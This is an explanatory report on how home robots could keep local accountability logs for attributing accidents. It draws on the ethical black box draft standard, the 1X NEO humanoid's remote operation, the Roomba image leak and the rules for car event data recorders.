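# Accountability logs for home robots without a central surveillance feed

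## What do home robots record today, and who might be responsible for a harm?

A home robot senses its surroundings in a household and moves through them under software control. Robot vacuum cleaners are the familiar kind. Humanoid robots, which have arms and hands and can open a door or carry a dish, are now entering their first homes. Both rely on sensors, often cameras, so they can record the people around them in detail. An accountability log is a record of this kind that an investigator uses after an injury or a breakage to work out what the robot sensed, which actions its software selected and what its motors did. The aim is attribution, which means establishing which person, component or organisation caused the harm. It is an open question whether attribution needs a central feed, which is a continuous stream of a robot's sensor data to a server run by a company or authority, or whether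 records kept in the home would be enough.

Take an invented accident. A humanoid robot carries a full kettle from the kitchen counter to the table, where a visitor is sitting. Just short of the table its hand opens, and the water scalds the visitor's forearm. Nobody was watching the hand. Quite different histories could end in that half-second:

- A resident or the visitor told the robot to put the kettle down, and it did so in the wrong place.
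- A remote operator, a person who sees through the robot's sensors and moves it from elsewhere, was steering the arm and let go too early.
- An intruder had broken into the robot's account or the home network and sent the command.
- A part failed: a cable in a finger snapped, or a touch sensor registered a firm grip on a handle that was slipping.
- The maker had sent out a software update the night before, and the new version gripped more weakly.
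- The model, the trained software that picks the robot's movements, misjudged where the table began.

Several of these causes may also combine. For example, a touch sensor drifts, the model stalls on the odd reading, an operator takes over with a lag in the video, and the robot drops the kettle. Each party has a reason to prefer one account over another. The resident would rather blame the sensor, the maker would rather blame the resident, and some of the parties also hold the evidence.

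### From sensors to motors

A robot of this sort repeats one loop many times a second, starting with reading its sensors. For NEO, a humanoid made by the California company 1X, the company's *NEO Factory* (2026) lists two fisheye cameras that run at 90 frames a second, microphones that detect the direction of a sound, and inertial sensors that measure tilt and acceleration. The hands also sense touch. Software then converts speech into text, and pixels into an estimate of where the kettle, the table and the people are.

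Next, the model computes the robot's next movement from the request and the current scene. In January 2026, 1X announced a model built around a video model, which is a network trained on footage to predict how a scene will unfold. The system uses these predictions to turn a request into robot actions. The way it handles a kettle comes from training rather than from a rule someone wrote, so when the model errs, there may be no faulty line of code for an investigator to find.

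A lower layer of software, the controller, then converts "move the hand forward, keep hold" into electric current for individual motors. In NEO, the motors pull on tendons that close the fingers. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reported that the hands combine touch sensing with force control. This lets the controller tighten or loosen the grip as the pressure changes. The robot then receives new pictures, and the loop starts again.

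When a remote operator takes over, their commands replace the model's output in this loop, while the cameras still supply the view and the controller still drives the motors. An intruder with stolen operator access would take over in the same way. Whether the model, the operator or an intruder sent the command, someone in the kitchen or watching a video of it would see much the same thing, the hand opening. Telling these cases apart requires data from inside the loop, such as the source of the command, so even complete footage from the house might not settle the kettle case.

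The loop does not depend on a distant server either. NEO carries a powerful processor, and 1X says that perception, reasoning and decisions run on the robot "without heavy cloud computing". When household data leaves the home, it is mostly for reasons other than running the loop.

### Which robots are in homes, and what they send out

Robot vacuums with cameras photograph the floor ahead to recognise obstacles, and some also record sound. Schneier (2024), in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, drew attention to the practice at Ecovacs, which makes the Deebot. A reader commenting on that piece quoted a 2020 engineering post about Ecovacs vacuums, which had recommended running the neural network offline on the robot to protect privacy. A vacuum can recognise obstacles without help from a server and still send the images to one.

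Intruders could gain access to home robots. One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums, according to a Fortune headline (2026). Access to so many at once suggests a weakness in something the vacuums shared, such as the maker's online service, rather than in a single household's network.

Humanoids are at an earlier stage. 1X opened pre-orders for NEO on 28 October 2025 and within five days had booked 10,000 robots, its whole capacity for a year. In April 2026 the company repeated its promise to ship the first ones in 2026, and added that the robots then leaving the factory were going first to its own staff, partly for testing in their homes. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming". Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile written for investors, describes initial consumer deployments as already under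 way. The two accounts seem to conflict unless the profile counts staff homes or a handful of early buyers. These reports suggest that, at the start of November 2026, NEO was in employees' homes and perhaps in a few others. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) promise customers no delivery date. Tesla now aims to deliver its humanoid, Optimus, to customers in late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

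NEO differs from a vacuum for attribution because a person may be controlling it remotely. Around the launch, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* judged that any task longer than about thirty seconds was probably too much for the robot alone. For harder chores, the owner books a session, and a 1X employee at the California headquarters sees and hears through the robot while moving it. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted operators would do most of the work at first. The owner can use an app to set when an operator may take over, which rooms are out of bounds, and whether the software blurs the people in view. 1X has not specified which functions will be autonomous at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. An investigator of the first kettle-type accident with a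 NEO would therefore have to ask about the operator early on.

1X's own documents leave much of the rest open. Anyone who pre-orders consents to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers the website, orders, marketing and job applications. The words "camera" and "microphone" do not appear in it, and it does not explain what happens to video recorded in a customer's home. The policy allows 1X to pass personal information to law enforcement, other authorities and private parties where the company believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate, and to a buyer if 1X is sold or goes bankrupt. It sets no fixed period for keeping data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's FAQ as saying that 1X uses data from household tasks to train NEO, builds no profile of the owner, does not sell the data and lets owners opt out. But The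 Jerusalem Post reported that 1X would ask early customers to agree to let operators look into their homes and to let the company gather training data. Perhaps the terms of sale, which a buyer sees only at the time of purchase, will reconcile the two accounts.

### Why makers want the data, and what the Roomba leak cost

Makers have legitimate reasons for wanting household data. It helps them train their models, because homes differ in light, clutter and furniture, and a model trained in only a few homes will fail in others. The Jerusalem Post quotes Børnich as saying that 1X cannot improve NEO without its customers' data. The data also helps with support, because an engineer who can see that a robot is stuck under a radiator can free it sooner.

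The reason most relevant to accidents is the search for defects across many homes. Suppose that a finger cable snaps in one robot out of 2,000 each year. Among 10,000 robots, about five would fail each year, enough for an engineer to notice a pattern, but each affected household would see only one failure. If logs never leave the house, nobody can see that pattern, which is a real drawback of keeping records local. The drawback may be smaller than it looks, because finding a weak cable takes motor currents, fault codes and part numbers, and very little video. 1X also says that it can trace every robot it builds down to the individual component, so one household's report of a broken part could lead engineers to other robots with parts from the same batch.

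However, images recorded by home robots can also leak. In 2020, workers in Venezuela were labelling images of home interiors captured by robot vacuums from iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba, so that its software could learn to recognise objects. They shared at least 15 of the images, including one of a woman on the toilet and another of a child, in social media groups where they talked about their work. MIT Technology Review broke the story in December 2022. A month later, its follow-up article *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) gave the accounts of nearly a dozen people who had tested vacuums for iRobot. In Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*, the reporter Eileen Guo explained that the images went from the testers' homes to iRobot's servers, and then to contractors such as Scale AI, a data-labelling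 company, which hired the workers.

iRobot replied that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer's data was involved. That is a fair point as far as it goes. The vacuums were development models, and one tester recalled a prominent sticker on his that warned of video recording. The agreement that testers showed to MIT Technology Review did allow iRobot to use video and images for machine learning. It never mentioned that people outside the company would look at them. Nor could the one person who signed speak for everybody else in the house. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI and said it had notified the people in the 15 images. The other testers who contacted the magazine had heard nothing.

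The images leaked through people whose job was to look at them, without anyone having to hack a vacuum. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that a security firm hired by the foundation, a non-profit that reviews the privacy of consumer products, examined a Roomba i3 in 2022 and found no issues. The leak involved training data from test machines, so it does not show how often a store of accident records would leak. But such a store would carry the same risk, because every employee, contractor and official with access could take a screenshot.

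### Three places to keep the record

One of the Roomba testers had assumed that the video was "only for internal validation if there was an issue". He had in mind an upload after an incident, where the robot keeps its data and sends the maker the relevant part only when something goes wrong. With a central feed, the maker would already have the data from the whole afternoon of the kettle accident and from every uneventful afternoon before it. The third arrangement is a local log, a time-ordered record of what the robot sensed, decided and did, stored on the robot or elsewhere in the home. One candidate is the "ethical black box" proposed by the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, which is modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. A local log leaves the house only if somebody hands it over or a court demands it, as courts have done with recordings from other household devices.

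A remote session with NEO is a live stream with a beginning and an end, so it fits none of these categories exactly. Whether it leaves a lasting record depends on what 1X saves.

When the log is kept at home, the resident who may have given the fatal command can tamper with the robot. The maker wrote the software that fills the log and can change that software remotely. Three standard cryptographic tools help when the parties distrust each other.

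A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The string has a fixed length, 64 characters in one common version. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can recover the file from its hash unless the file is simple enough that they can guess its contents and test the guess. Two people with copies of a 300-page contract can check that the copies match by each computing a hash and comparing the results over the telephone. But a person who alters a log can also hash the altered version, so a hash can expose the change only if someone has kept the original hash out of that person's reach.

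A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key, a secret number linked to a second number, the public key, which anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the hash of a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. In electronic passports, the issuing state signs the data on the chip and a border gate checks the signature, which exposes a forger who changes the date of birth. The check does not show that the date is correct. The signature would be valid even if a clerk had typed the wrong year, and a robot with a faulty touch sensor would likewise put a valid signature on a false reading.

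Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A household could encrypt its robot's log to prevent a burglar or a curious repair technician from reading it. But encrypted data can still be erased, so a resident who fears what the log holds about the kettle can wipe it.

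## What must a robot's record contain?

Hashes, signatures and encryption protect whatever a log holds, so their value depends on what the robot recorded. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) describes a cleaning robot left in a room that is empty except for a vase. The owner returns an hour later and finds the vase broken. The robot's log holds the time of each knock against its bumper. Knocks usually come about 30 seconds apart, the time the robot takes to cross the room, or 5 seconds apart when it turns. One came after 15 seconds, so the robot probably hit something in the middle of the floor, where the vase stood. But it may have hit a cat, which took fright and jumped into the vase.

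A record of the robot's position every five seconds might also have settled the matter, as might a reading of how hard the obstacle pushed back, since a wall resists more than a vase does. A vacuum's designer could easily have thought of neither, so Kacianka and colleagues want logs that makers can extend after the sale. They concede that a log captures only the kinds of event somebody expected. Witnesses fill some of the gaps. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteer investigators read the recorder's data alongside testimony about a staged accident.

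### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry a recorder that continuously stores sensor readings and the relevant internal state. Without one, they argued, investigators will struggle to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and robots are unlikely to win the public's trust. The box is called "ethical" because it would be unethical not to have one, as Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) put it in *Robot Accident Investigation*.

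The 2020 paper listed what such a recorder should hold for Pepper, a robot with 25 sensors, 20 motors and a touchscreen. The list includes samples of images and sound, accelerometer readings, touches on the screen, and what the robot says and displays. It also includes battery level, WiFi status, the robot's position in its surroundings and its software's high-level decisions. For spoken commands, the recorder would ideally keep both the raw audio and the speech recogniser's text, so that an investigator can tell a bad order from a misheard one.

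Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard with three types of record. A single "meta data" record names the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder software and a responsible person with contact details. A single "data data" record is an index of the number of stored records, the dates of the oldest and newest, and the location for the next one. The remaining records, called "robot data", each have a date and time and hold what the robot sensed, decided and did.

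Two fields in the robot data can help find the cause of the kettle accident. One records the position the software commanded a motor to reach, and the other records the position the motor actually reached. If the software commanded the hand to stay closed and it opened anyway, the likely cause is a cable or a motor. If the software commanded the hand to open, the cause is the model, its sensor readings or a person. Other fields hold images, sound, touch and temperature readings, text commands and the robot's replies. A decision field holds a four-digit code and, where available, a reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected".

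Data flow only from the robot to the recorder. The recorder "cannot and must not interfere with the operation of the robot", Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). This rule excludes the recorder as a possible cause of the robot's behavior. It also conflicts with an advertised use of the black box, which is to help a robot answer an owner who asks "Why did you just do that?" To answer, the robot would have to read its own recorder, which would break the rule, as acknowledged in a footnote in the draft.

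Winfield and his colleagues tried recorders on two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, before they wrote their draft standard. Winfield called it incomplete in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) because it covers only the data and their format. Its main weakness as a basis for attribution is that it requires so little. The only mandatory fields in the robot data are the record's size, the dates and times, and a checksum. Even the two motor fields are optional, so a recorder could comply without storing anything the robot did. The robot's version and serial numbers are optional too. Regulation does not make up for this, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), which found that robotics had no equivalent yet of the traceability rules for vehicle software.

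The suggested timing would also fail in the kettle case. Under the draft's defaults, a recorder samples motors every two seconds and cameras every ten, which may be enough for a slow robot on wheels. The hand opened within half a second, so three times out of four the recorder would take no motor reading as it opened. The next reading would show an open hand, but not whether the command changed or the cable failed first.

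Each record ends with a checksum, a short number that the recorder computes from the rest of the record so that a later reader can detect damage. The draft specifies a "64-bit non-cryptographic hash function", still to be chosen, but the field has room for only eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits. The size matters less than the choice of a non-cryptographic function. Such functions are fast and good at catching random errors, such as those from a failing memory chip, but a forger can alter a record and compute a new checksum for it. Detecting forgery requires cryptographic protection on top of the format.

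### Additions for a robot that runs on a learned model

The decision field suits a robot whose programmer listed its options. For the e-puck, Winfield suggested 1 for stop, 2 for turn left and 3 for turn right. A learned model like 1X's has no numbered list of choices, so the closest substitute for a reason code is enough data to rerun the decision.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to replay an incident involving a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They need the complete input to the model, the exact versions of the model and the system around it, the same runtime environment, and settings such as the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. With all of these, an engineer could replay the half-second before the kettle fell and see whether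 the model again orders the hand to open. If the touch sensor had drifted, the engineer could then correct only that reading and run the model again. If the hand now stays closed, the drift was a cause of the accident.

A home log can supply the input and the name of the model version, but the model itself will often be available only from the maker, if the maker has kept it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log what changed in each version and set up secure access for investigators. The replay would still depend on the cooperation of the maker, which may be at fault.

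Sources disagree about whether to keep the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models generate before they act. Ezell and colleagues would keep it, as would *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which recommends that logs include rejected plans. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores only the proposed action, on the grounds that traces vary between providers and versions, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may fall under contracts that forbid logging them. The trace is also imperfect evidence, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, because it does not always match the computation that led to the action. A home robot should probably keep the trace briefly, and investigators should treat it as a lead. For example, if the trace places the edge of the table ten centimetres too far forward, an investigator can compare that with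 the images.

*Traceable World State* (2026) describes a more structured record, which stores the robot's estimate of its surroundings as numbered snapshots. Each snapshot has a confidence level and a pointer to the evidence behind it, so an investigator could look up the software's estimate of where the table was and the image that led to it. The prototype passed 38 conformance tests, but these tested software, not a robot in a kitchen. The approach also requires the robot to keep an explicit estimate of its surroundings, and a model that goes straight from pixels to movements may not keep one.

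Other software may alter the model's output before it reaches the motors. If the model proposes a firm grip, a safety limiter reduces it to protect the fingers, and the handle slips, a log with only the final command would wrongly suggest that the model chose the weaker grip. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, therefore recommends logging both the proposed and the executed action, along with the authorisation decision between them. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds the version of the rule that allowed or refused the action. The log should also include safety stops because, as the survey points out, stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is carrying a load. A stop that cut the power to NEO's fingers might have made it drop the kettle.

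The record must also show the source of every command. The draft standard's text field can store the word "Halt", but it has no place to record who gave the order. For a home robot, the source might be a voice in the room, a resident's phone, an operator's session or the maker's update service. A name alone is weak evidence, because an intruder with a stolen login would appear in the log as the operator. Recording the account, device and network address together gives an investigator more to check.

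Handovers between the model and a remote operator need a separate entry. The survey lists who or what was in control, when control changed, what information supported the change and whether the recipient took over. The last item is easy to leave out. For example, the model might pause with the kettle in mid-air and request help while the operator's video is still loading. For a second or two nobody would be controlling the robot, and each side may be waiting for the other. The home log can show when the robot sent each video frame and when each command arrived, but only the maker's systems can record what appeared on the operator's screen in between.

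Finally, the log should identify the robot's parts. China has begun to do this for humanoids by giving each robot a 29-character identity code, as 周 (2026) reported in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* for the news agency Xinhua. After replacing a key part, a service company has to link the code to the robot again and repeat the tests. By June 2026, about 28,000 robots had codes. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee behind the scheme, argued that without a trustworthy, real-time chain of data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defective product. His argument supports recording in real time but leaves open whether the record has to leave the house.

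### Ring buffers and triggers

A recorder with fixed storage must eventually discard data. The usual solution is a ring buffer, in which the newest data overwrite the oldest. The draft standard uses this method: the recorder fills slots 1 to *n* in order, then starts again at slot 1. How far back the record reaches depends on storage size and recording rate. Winfield and colleagues put it at 17 to 25 hours for a flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's event data recorder.

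Short buffers need a trigger, a condition that makes the recorder save their contents before they are overwritten. If a robot keeps a rolling minute of video and its arm strikes a door frame, the recorder copies the minute before the impact and the 30 seconds after it to protected storage, then resumes overwriting old video. In cars, the trigger is typically a sudden change in speed.

A trigger borrowed from cars would miss the kettle. Nothing struck the robot; its hand merely became lighter. A sudden loss of load could serve as a trigger for that accident, but other harms give the recorder nothing so distinct:

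- A robot helping a frail man out of his chair holds his forearm too tightly for several minutes, always within its normal range of force.
- It tells a resident that she has not yet taken her evening tablets, when she has.
- A daughter finds a bruise on Thursday that could date from any day that week.

A robot can cause harm by failing to act. In an invented case, Winfield and colleagues describe Rose, an elderly woman who falls from a chair while reaching into a kitchen cupboard. Her robot should call for help but wanders about the flat until a neighbour arrives. The robot did not register the fall, so a recorder triggered by falls would have missed it. The fictional investigators find the cause in 24 hours of continuous data. The robot had kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the home's sensors, and had asked aloud for help with the connection. Its own sensors were also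 producing errors, almost certainly because a cleaner had been wiping it with disinfectant. The same paper lists deception, over-reliance and violations of dignity among the harms a social robot can cause, none of which a sensor threshold can detect.

More triggers would catch more incidents. The survey of embodied systems recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries, abnormal contact and human corrections, and a resident could have a button that saves the last few minutes. But each false alarm also saves footage of someone's home. Protected storage can also fill up, so a person with something to hide could set off triggers until the recorder had no room for the clip that mattered or began deleting old ones.

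A robot's record must also cover a long enough period to show gradual wear, such as a finger cable that stretches over three weeks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives declining grasp quality and more frequent interventions as signs that a safety margin is shrinking, even when no single event counts as a failure.

### How much the log must store

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed open questions about the black box: which data to record, how often, over what period, and how to keep them private. Engineers who debug robots would rather record everything, which is reasonable in a laboratory. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for recordings of all the sensors, ideally without compression loss, plus the controller's variables and the robot's configuration over time. An engineer can then drag a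 slider through the run and watch a 3D reconstruction.

For a home, some arithmetic helps. Assume a humanoid with 40 joints that is active for four hours a day. For each joint the recorder stores the commanded position, the actual position and the motor current, at 4 bytes each, 100 times a second:

40 × 3 × 4 bytes × 100 per second = 48,000 bytes per second, or 48 kB/s

Over a four-hour day, or 14,400 seconds, the motor history comes to about 0.7 GB, which makes about 21 GB over 30 days. Adding the model's proposed position as a fourth value would raise the 30-day total to 28 GB. Four cameras, each producing compressed video at 5 megabits a second, would together produce 2.5 megabytes a second, or 36 GB in a four-hour day, as much as 52 days of motor history.

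Replaying the model requires the exact images it received, and compression changes them. If the model takes in two uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels ten times a second, storing them adds about 3 megabytes a second to the record, slightly more than the video does. Keeping the images for a few minutes is practical, but keeping them for weeks would waste storage.

These figures support a tiered log that keeps the bulkiest and most intimate data for the shortest time. The sizes below use the three-value motor record and assume 1,000 event entries a day at 200 bytes each.

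| Contents | How long | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Events: commands and their sources, decisions to allow or refuse an action, handovers, safety stops, fault codes, software and model versions, part numbers | 1 year | under 0.1 GB |
| Motor history: commanded position, actual position and current for each joint | 30 days | 21 GB |
| Video and exact model input | last 10 minutes of activity | 3.3 GB |
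| 90-second clips saved by a trigger | 30 days, or longer after a reported harm | 0.5 GB each |

With 100 saved clips, the whole log needs about 75 GB, which fits on a memory card. Thirty days of continuous video would need about 1.1 TB, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a better reason than storage to keep video short, because a month of indoor footage would expose the household's private life to any burglar, hacker or estranged partner who got hold of it.

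The 30-day period has some precedent. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation. They cite Anthropic, which stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Their proposal concerns logs on a company's servers, but a storage device in the home could apply the same rule.

*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a working prototype of a black box for hospital transport robots, built from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The design gives the box a power supply independent of the robot. The owner can cap the recording frequency for each data source, and a filter drops readings that have hardly changed. Such filters save a lot of space, but they should compare each reading with the last one stored. If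 they compare it with the one immediately before it, a slow drift never enters the log. The plan was for the hospital robots to copy their data to a central server after each mission, a step that a purely local log would leave out.

The tiers make it harder to investigate harms that someone notices late. When the daughter finds the bruise on Thursday, Monday's video is gone unless a trigger saved it. The motor history may show that the robot's right hand gripped something firmly for six minutes on Monday afternoon, and the event log may show that no operator was connected. But it may be impossible to tell whether the hand held her father's arm or the handle of a laundry basket.

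### What the log reveals without video

A log without video can still reveal private details about a household. An investigator can deduce the robot's posture from its joint positions, as Winfield and colleagues note, and 100 readings a second are enough to animate its movements. The motor currents indicate how much weight it bears. Combined with the robot's position in the home, these data might show that at 3:10 a.m. most nights it goes to the back bedroom, supports a heavy load on both arms for several seconds and walks slowly to the bathroom. Anybody who read this would learn that someone in the house cannot get to the toilet alone. Gaps in the data also show when the family goes on holiday.

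The text of commands is in some respects more sensitive. People will ask a robot to fetch a pregnancy test, hide the whisky or turn away a certain visitor. But the robot's replies are the only record of the false advice about the tablets, so deleting all text after ten minutes would leave no way to investigate harm caused by what a robot says. One compromise is to keep the full text for a few days, then only the type of command, its time and its source. Even the source can reveal too much. Recognising residents by their voices would identify the speaker, but the robot would have to store voiceprints, perhaps including those of children and guests. Recording only "a voice in the kitchen" avoids this, but the investigator then can't tell which of the people in the kitchen spoke.

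People who share a home can also have different interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends interfaces through which users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. In a shared home, such an interface would let a husband follow his wife's day, or an employer follow a live-in carer's. Even if a local log keeps the data from the robot's maker, the people who live with the robot can still use it to surveil one another.

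Makers can reduce the detail as the data gets older. After a week, the recorder could keep one motor reading a second instead of 100, along with the highest current in that second so that a jammed finger still stands out. It could also replace exact coordinates with the name of the room. Each step removes evidence. For example, one reading a second would no longer show whether the hand opened before or after the command.

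China may soon require makers to confront this trade-off. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for a compulsory standard on the ethical design of humanoids, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The standard would cover the tracing of responsibility and require automatic protection in private settings and the deletion of data within a time limit. These aims can conflict in the bathroom, where a wet floor makes a fall likely but few people want a camera. A robot could stop buffering images at the door and continue to log its motor activity and commands. After a fall, investigators would know how its arms had moved and on whose instruction, but they would have to ask the resident what else had happened.

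## What have event data recorders in cars achieved?

Cars already keep a local log in an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. The data stay in the car until someone retrieves them. In *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a regulation that lengthens the recordings, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 99.5% of passenger cars and other light vehicles of model year 2021 had a recorder that met its rules. EDRs have settled many arguments about what a driver did. They have been less useful for cars that partly drive themselves, as a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida showed.

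### How the recorder works

The EDR usually shares a control unit with the airbags. While the car is being driven, it keeps its latest readings in a ring buffer. It saves them when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset fires, whichever comes first. Hard braking slows a car by only about 5 km/h in that time, so a sharp stop alone leaves no record.

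After a trigger, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory. The crash may have cut off the battery, so capacitors, components that hold a small electric charge, power the device until it finishes writing. If a front airbag fired, the recorder must lock the record against overwriting. A later event can replace the record of a milder impact.

The American rule, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists 15 data elements that every EDR must store. They include the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on before the crash, and the change in speed during the crash. Others cover the driver's seat belt, the airbag warning lamp, the moment each front airbag fired, and the number of impacts. One element shows whether the recorder wrote the complete file, so an investigator can tell if a record was cut short. Recording steering is optional, but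 a manufacturer that does so must follow the prescribed format.

An investigator reads the record by plugging a physical tool into the car's diagnostic port or directly into the control unit. Copying the data leaves the original intact. Manufacturers must make a suitable tool commercially available, so a police officer or the other side's expert in a dispute can read the data without the manufacturer's help.

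Part 563 is much stricter about what must be recorded than the draft standard for robots, in which nearly every field is optional. But it applies only to cars whose makers choose to fit a recorder. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making EDRs compulsory, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019 because almost all new cars already had one.

### Why the regulator wanted 20 seconds

Under the original 2006 rule, an EDR stores speed, accelerator and brake readings twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. NHTSA first proposed eight seconds but settled on five, partly because it feared that a longer recording would overload the processor and lose data.

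Five seconds of recording before a crash turned out to be too little. In a study that Congress ordered in 2015, researchers at Virginia Tech compared recordings from real crashes with the manoeuvres that drivers had made to avoid them. The recorder missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. The researchers then used footage and measurements from ordinary drivers' cars to work out that covering nine in ten cases would take about 12 seconds of recording for rear-end crashes and between 16 and 19 for intersections, depending on the number of lanes.

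In December 2024, NHTSA extended the pre-crash recording to 20 seconds and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten. Each affected data element goes from roughly 10 readings to 200. The longer window can show a car running a stop sign, or a driver correcting course before leaving the road. The higher rate helps establish the order of events. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres between readings at the old rate and under 3 metres at the new one. NHTSA also expects the extra detail to help identify drivers who pressed the wrong pedal.

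The agency had seen the value of such readings when it investigated Toyota cars that had allegedly accelerated by themselves. From 2010 it collected data from the cars' EDRs, and it credits that data with helping to establish the root cause of each crash studied. If a driver remembers standing on the brake but the EDR recorded the accelerator fully down and the brake off, that is strong evidence that the driver pressed the wrong pedal.

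The new rule was due to apply from September 2027. Manufacturers objected that they would need more permanent memory and larger capacitors, since a longer recording takes longer to write after the power fails. NHTSA gave them more time in *Event Data Recorders* (May 2026). The rule now applies to 25% of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles from September 2028, rising each September to 50% in 2029, 75% in 2030 and 100% in 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that compliance needed only minor software work and a little memory, and that people would lose the rule's safety benefits during the delay.

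Full compliance will come sixteen years after the order from Congress, even though the required data would take up no more space than a small photo file. Makers of home robots could avoid this delay by putting generous memory and backup power into their first models, since adding them to a finished design is expensive.

### How far to trust the readings

Part 563 requires the recorded speed to be accurate to within 1 km/h, and the change in speed during the crash to within 10%. However, the recorded speed is the one the car indicated, which usually comes from wheel rotation. If the wheels lock on ice, the recorded speed can fall towards zero while the car keeps sliding. A reconstruction expert would check the record against skid marks and damage to the bodywork.

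The EDR also stores any errors from its sensors. If the accelerator's electronics report a pressed pedal when nobody is touching it, the EDR records a pressed pedal. The brake reading helps as a check because it comes from a different switch. A robot's log needs the same kind of cross-check. If the touch sensor in the hand registers a firm grip on the kettle but the motor current indicates an empty hand, one of the readings is wrong.

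Some crashes leave no record. If a 1,600 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, it loses only about 2.4 km/h even if it carries the pedestrian along on the bonnet, far below the 8 km/h threshold. Unless a restraint fires, the EDR may save nothing, even if the pedestrian dies. UN Regulation No. 160, the international counterpart of Part 563, covers some of these crashes by adding another trigger, the activation of a safety system for people outside the car, such as a bonnet that pops up to soften the blow. An impact trigger would miss the falling kettle in the same way.

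### Who may read the record

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or, for a leased car, of the person leasing it. Others may retrieve the data only in these circumstances:

- A court or an administrative authority authorises it.
- The owner or lessee consents, in writing, electronically or in a recorded statement. Signing up to a subscription that explains the retrieval and use of the data counts as consent.
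- Federal investigators need the data for a safety inquiry, and they withhold personal information.
- Emergency medical services need the data to decide on or arrange a response.
- Researchers study traffic safety with the data, again without disclosing personal information.

A household might want a similar arrangement for its robot, in which the owner keeps the record and a court can still obtain it. The exception for subscriptions is a weak point, because a robot that depends on an online service will come with terms that the owner has to accept, and the maker could use those terms to give itself access.

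The Driver Privacy Act borrows its definition of event data from Part 563, which excludes audio and video. A similar law for robots would not protect the most sensitive part of the record. The act also protects only data stored in the EDR itself, so it does not give the owner control of a copy on the manufacturer's servers.

Giving owners rights over the data does not prevent tampering, since owners may also have something to hide. In its response to the proposed delay, a vehicle technology group at the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, warned that unauthorised people could use a car's diagnostic port to obtain or delete data after a crash. NHTSA reports that the group wanted encrypted digital keys to limit access to the owner and those with a legal exception. Part 563's lock stops the recorder from overwriting an airbag record, but it does not stop someone from physically destroying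 the recorder.

### Recording who was in control

Ordinary EDRs were designed for cars driven by people. When software can steer and brake, investigators also need to know whether the person or the software was driving, much as they would need to know whether a remote operator or the model was moving a robot's arm.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver, requires a separate recorder called the data storage system for automated driving. The recorder logs each time the driving system switches on or off, and the reason. It also logs requests for the driver to take over, overrides by steering, braking or accelerating, emergency manoeuvres, and serious faults. It stores no pictures, so the record is small and reveals fairly little about the people in the car.

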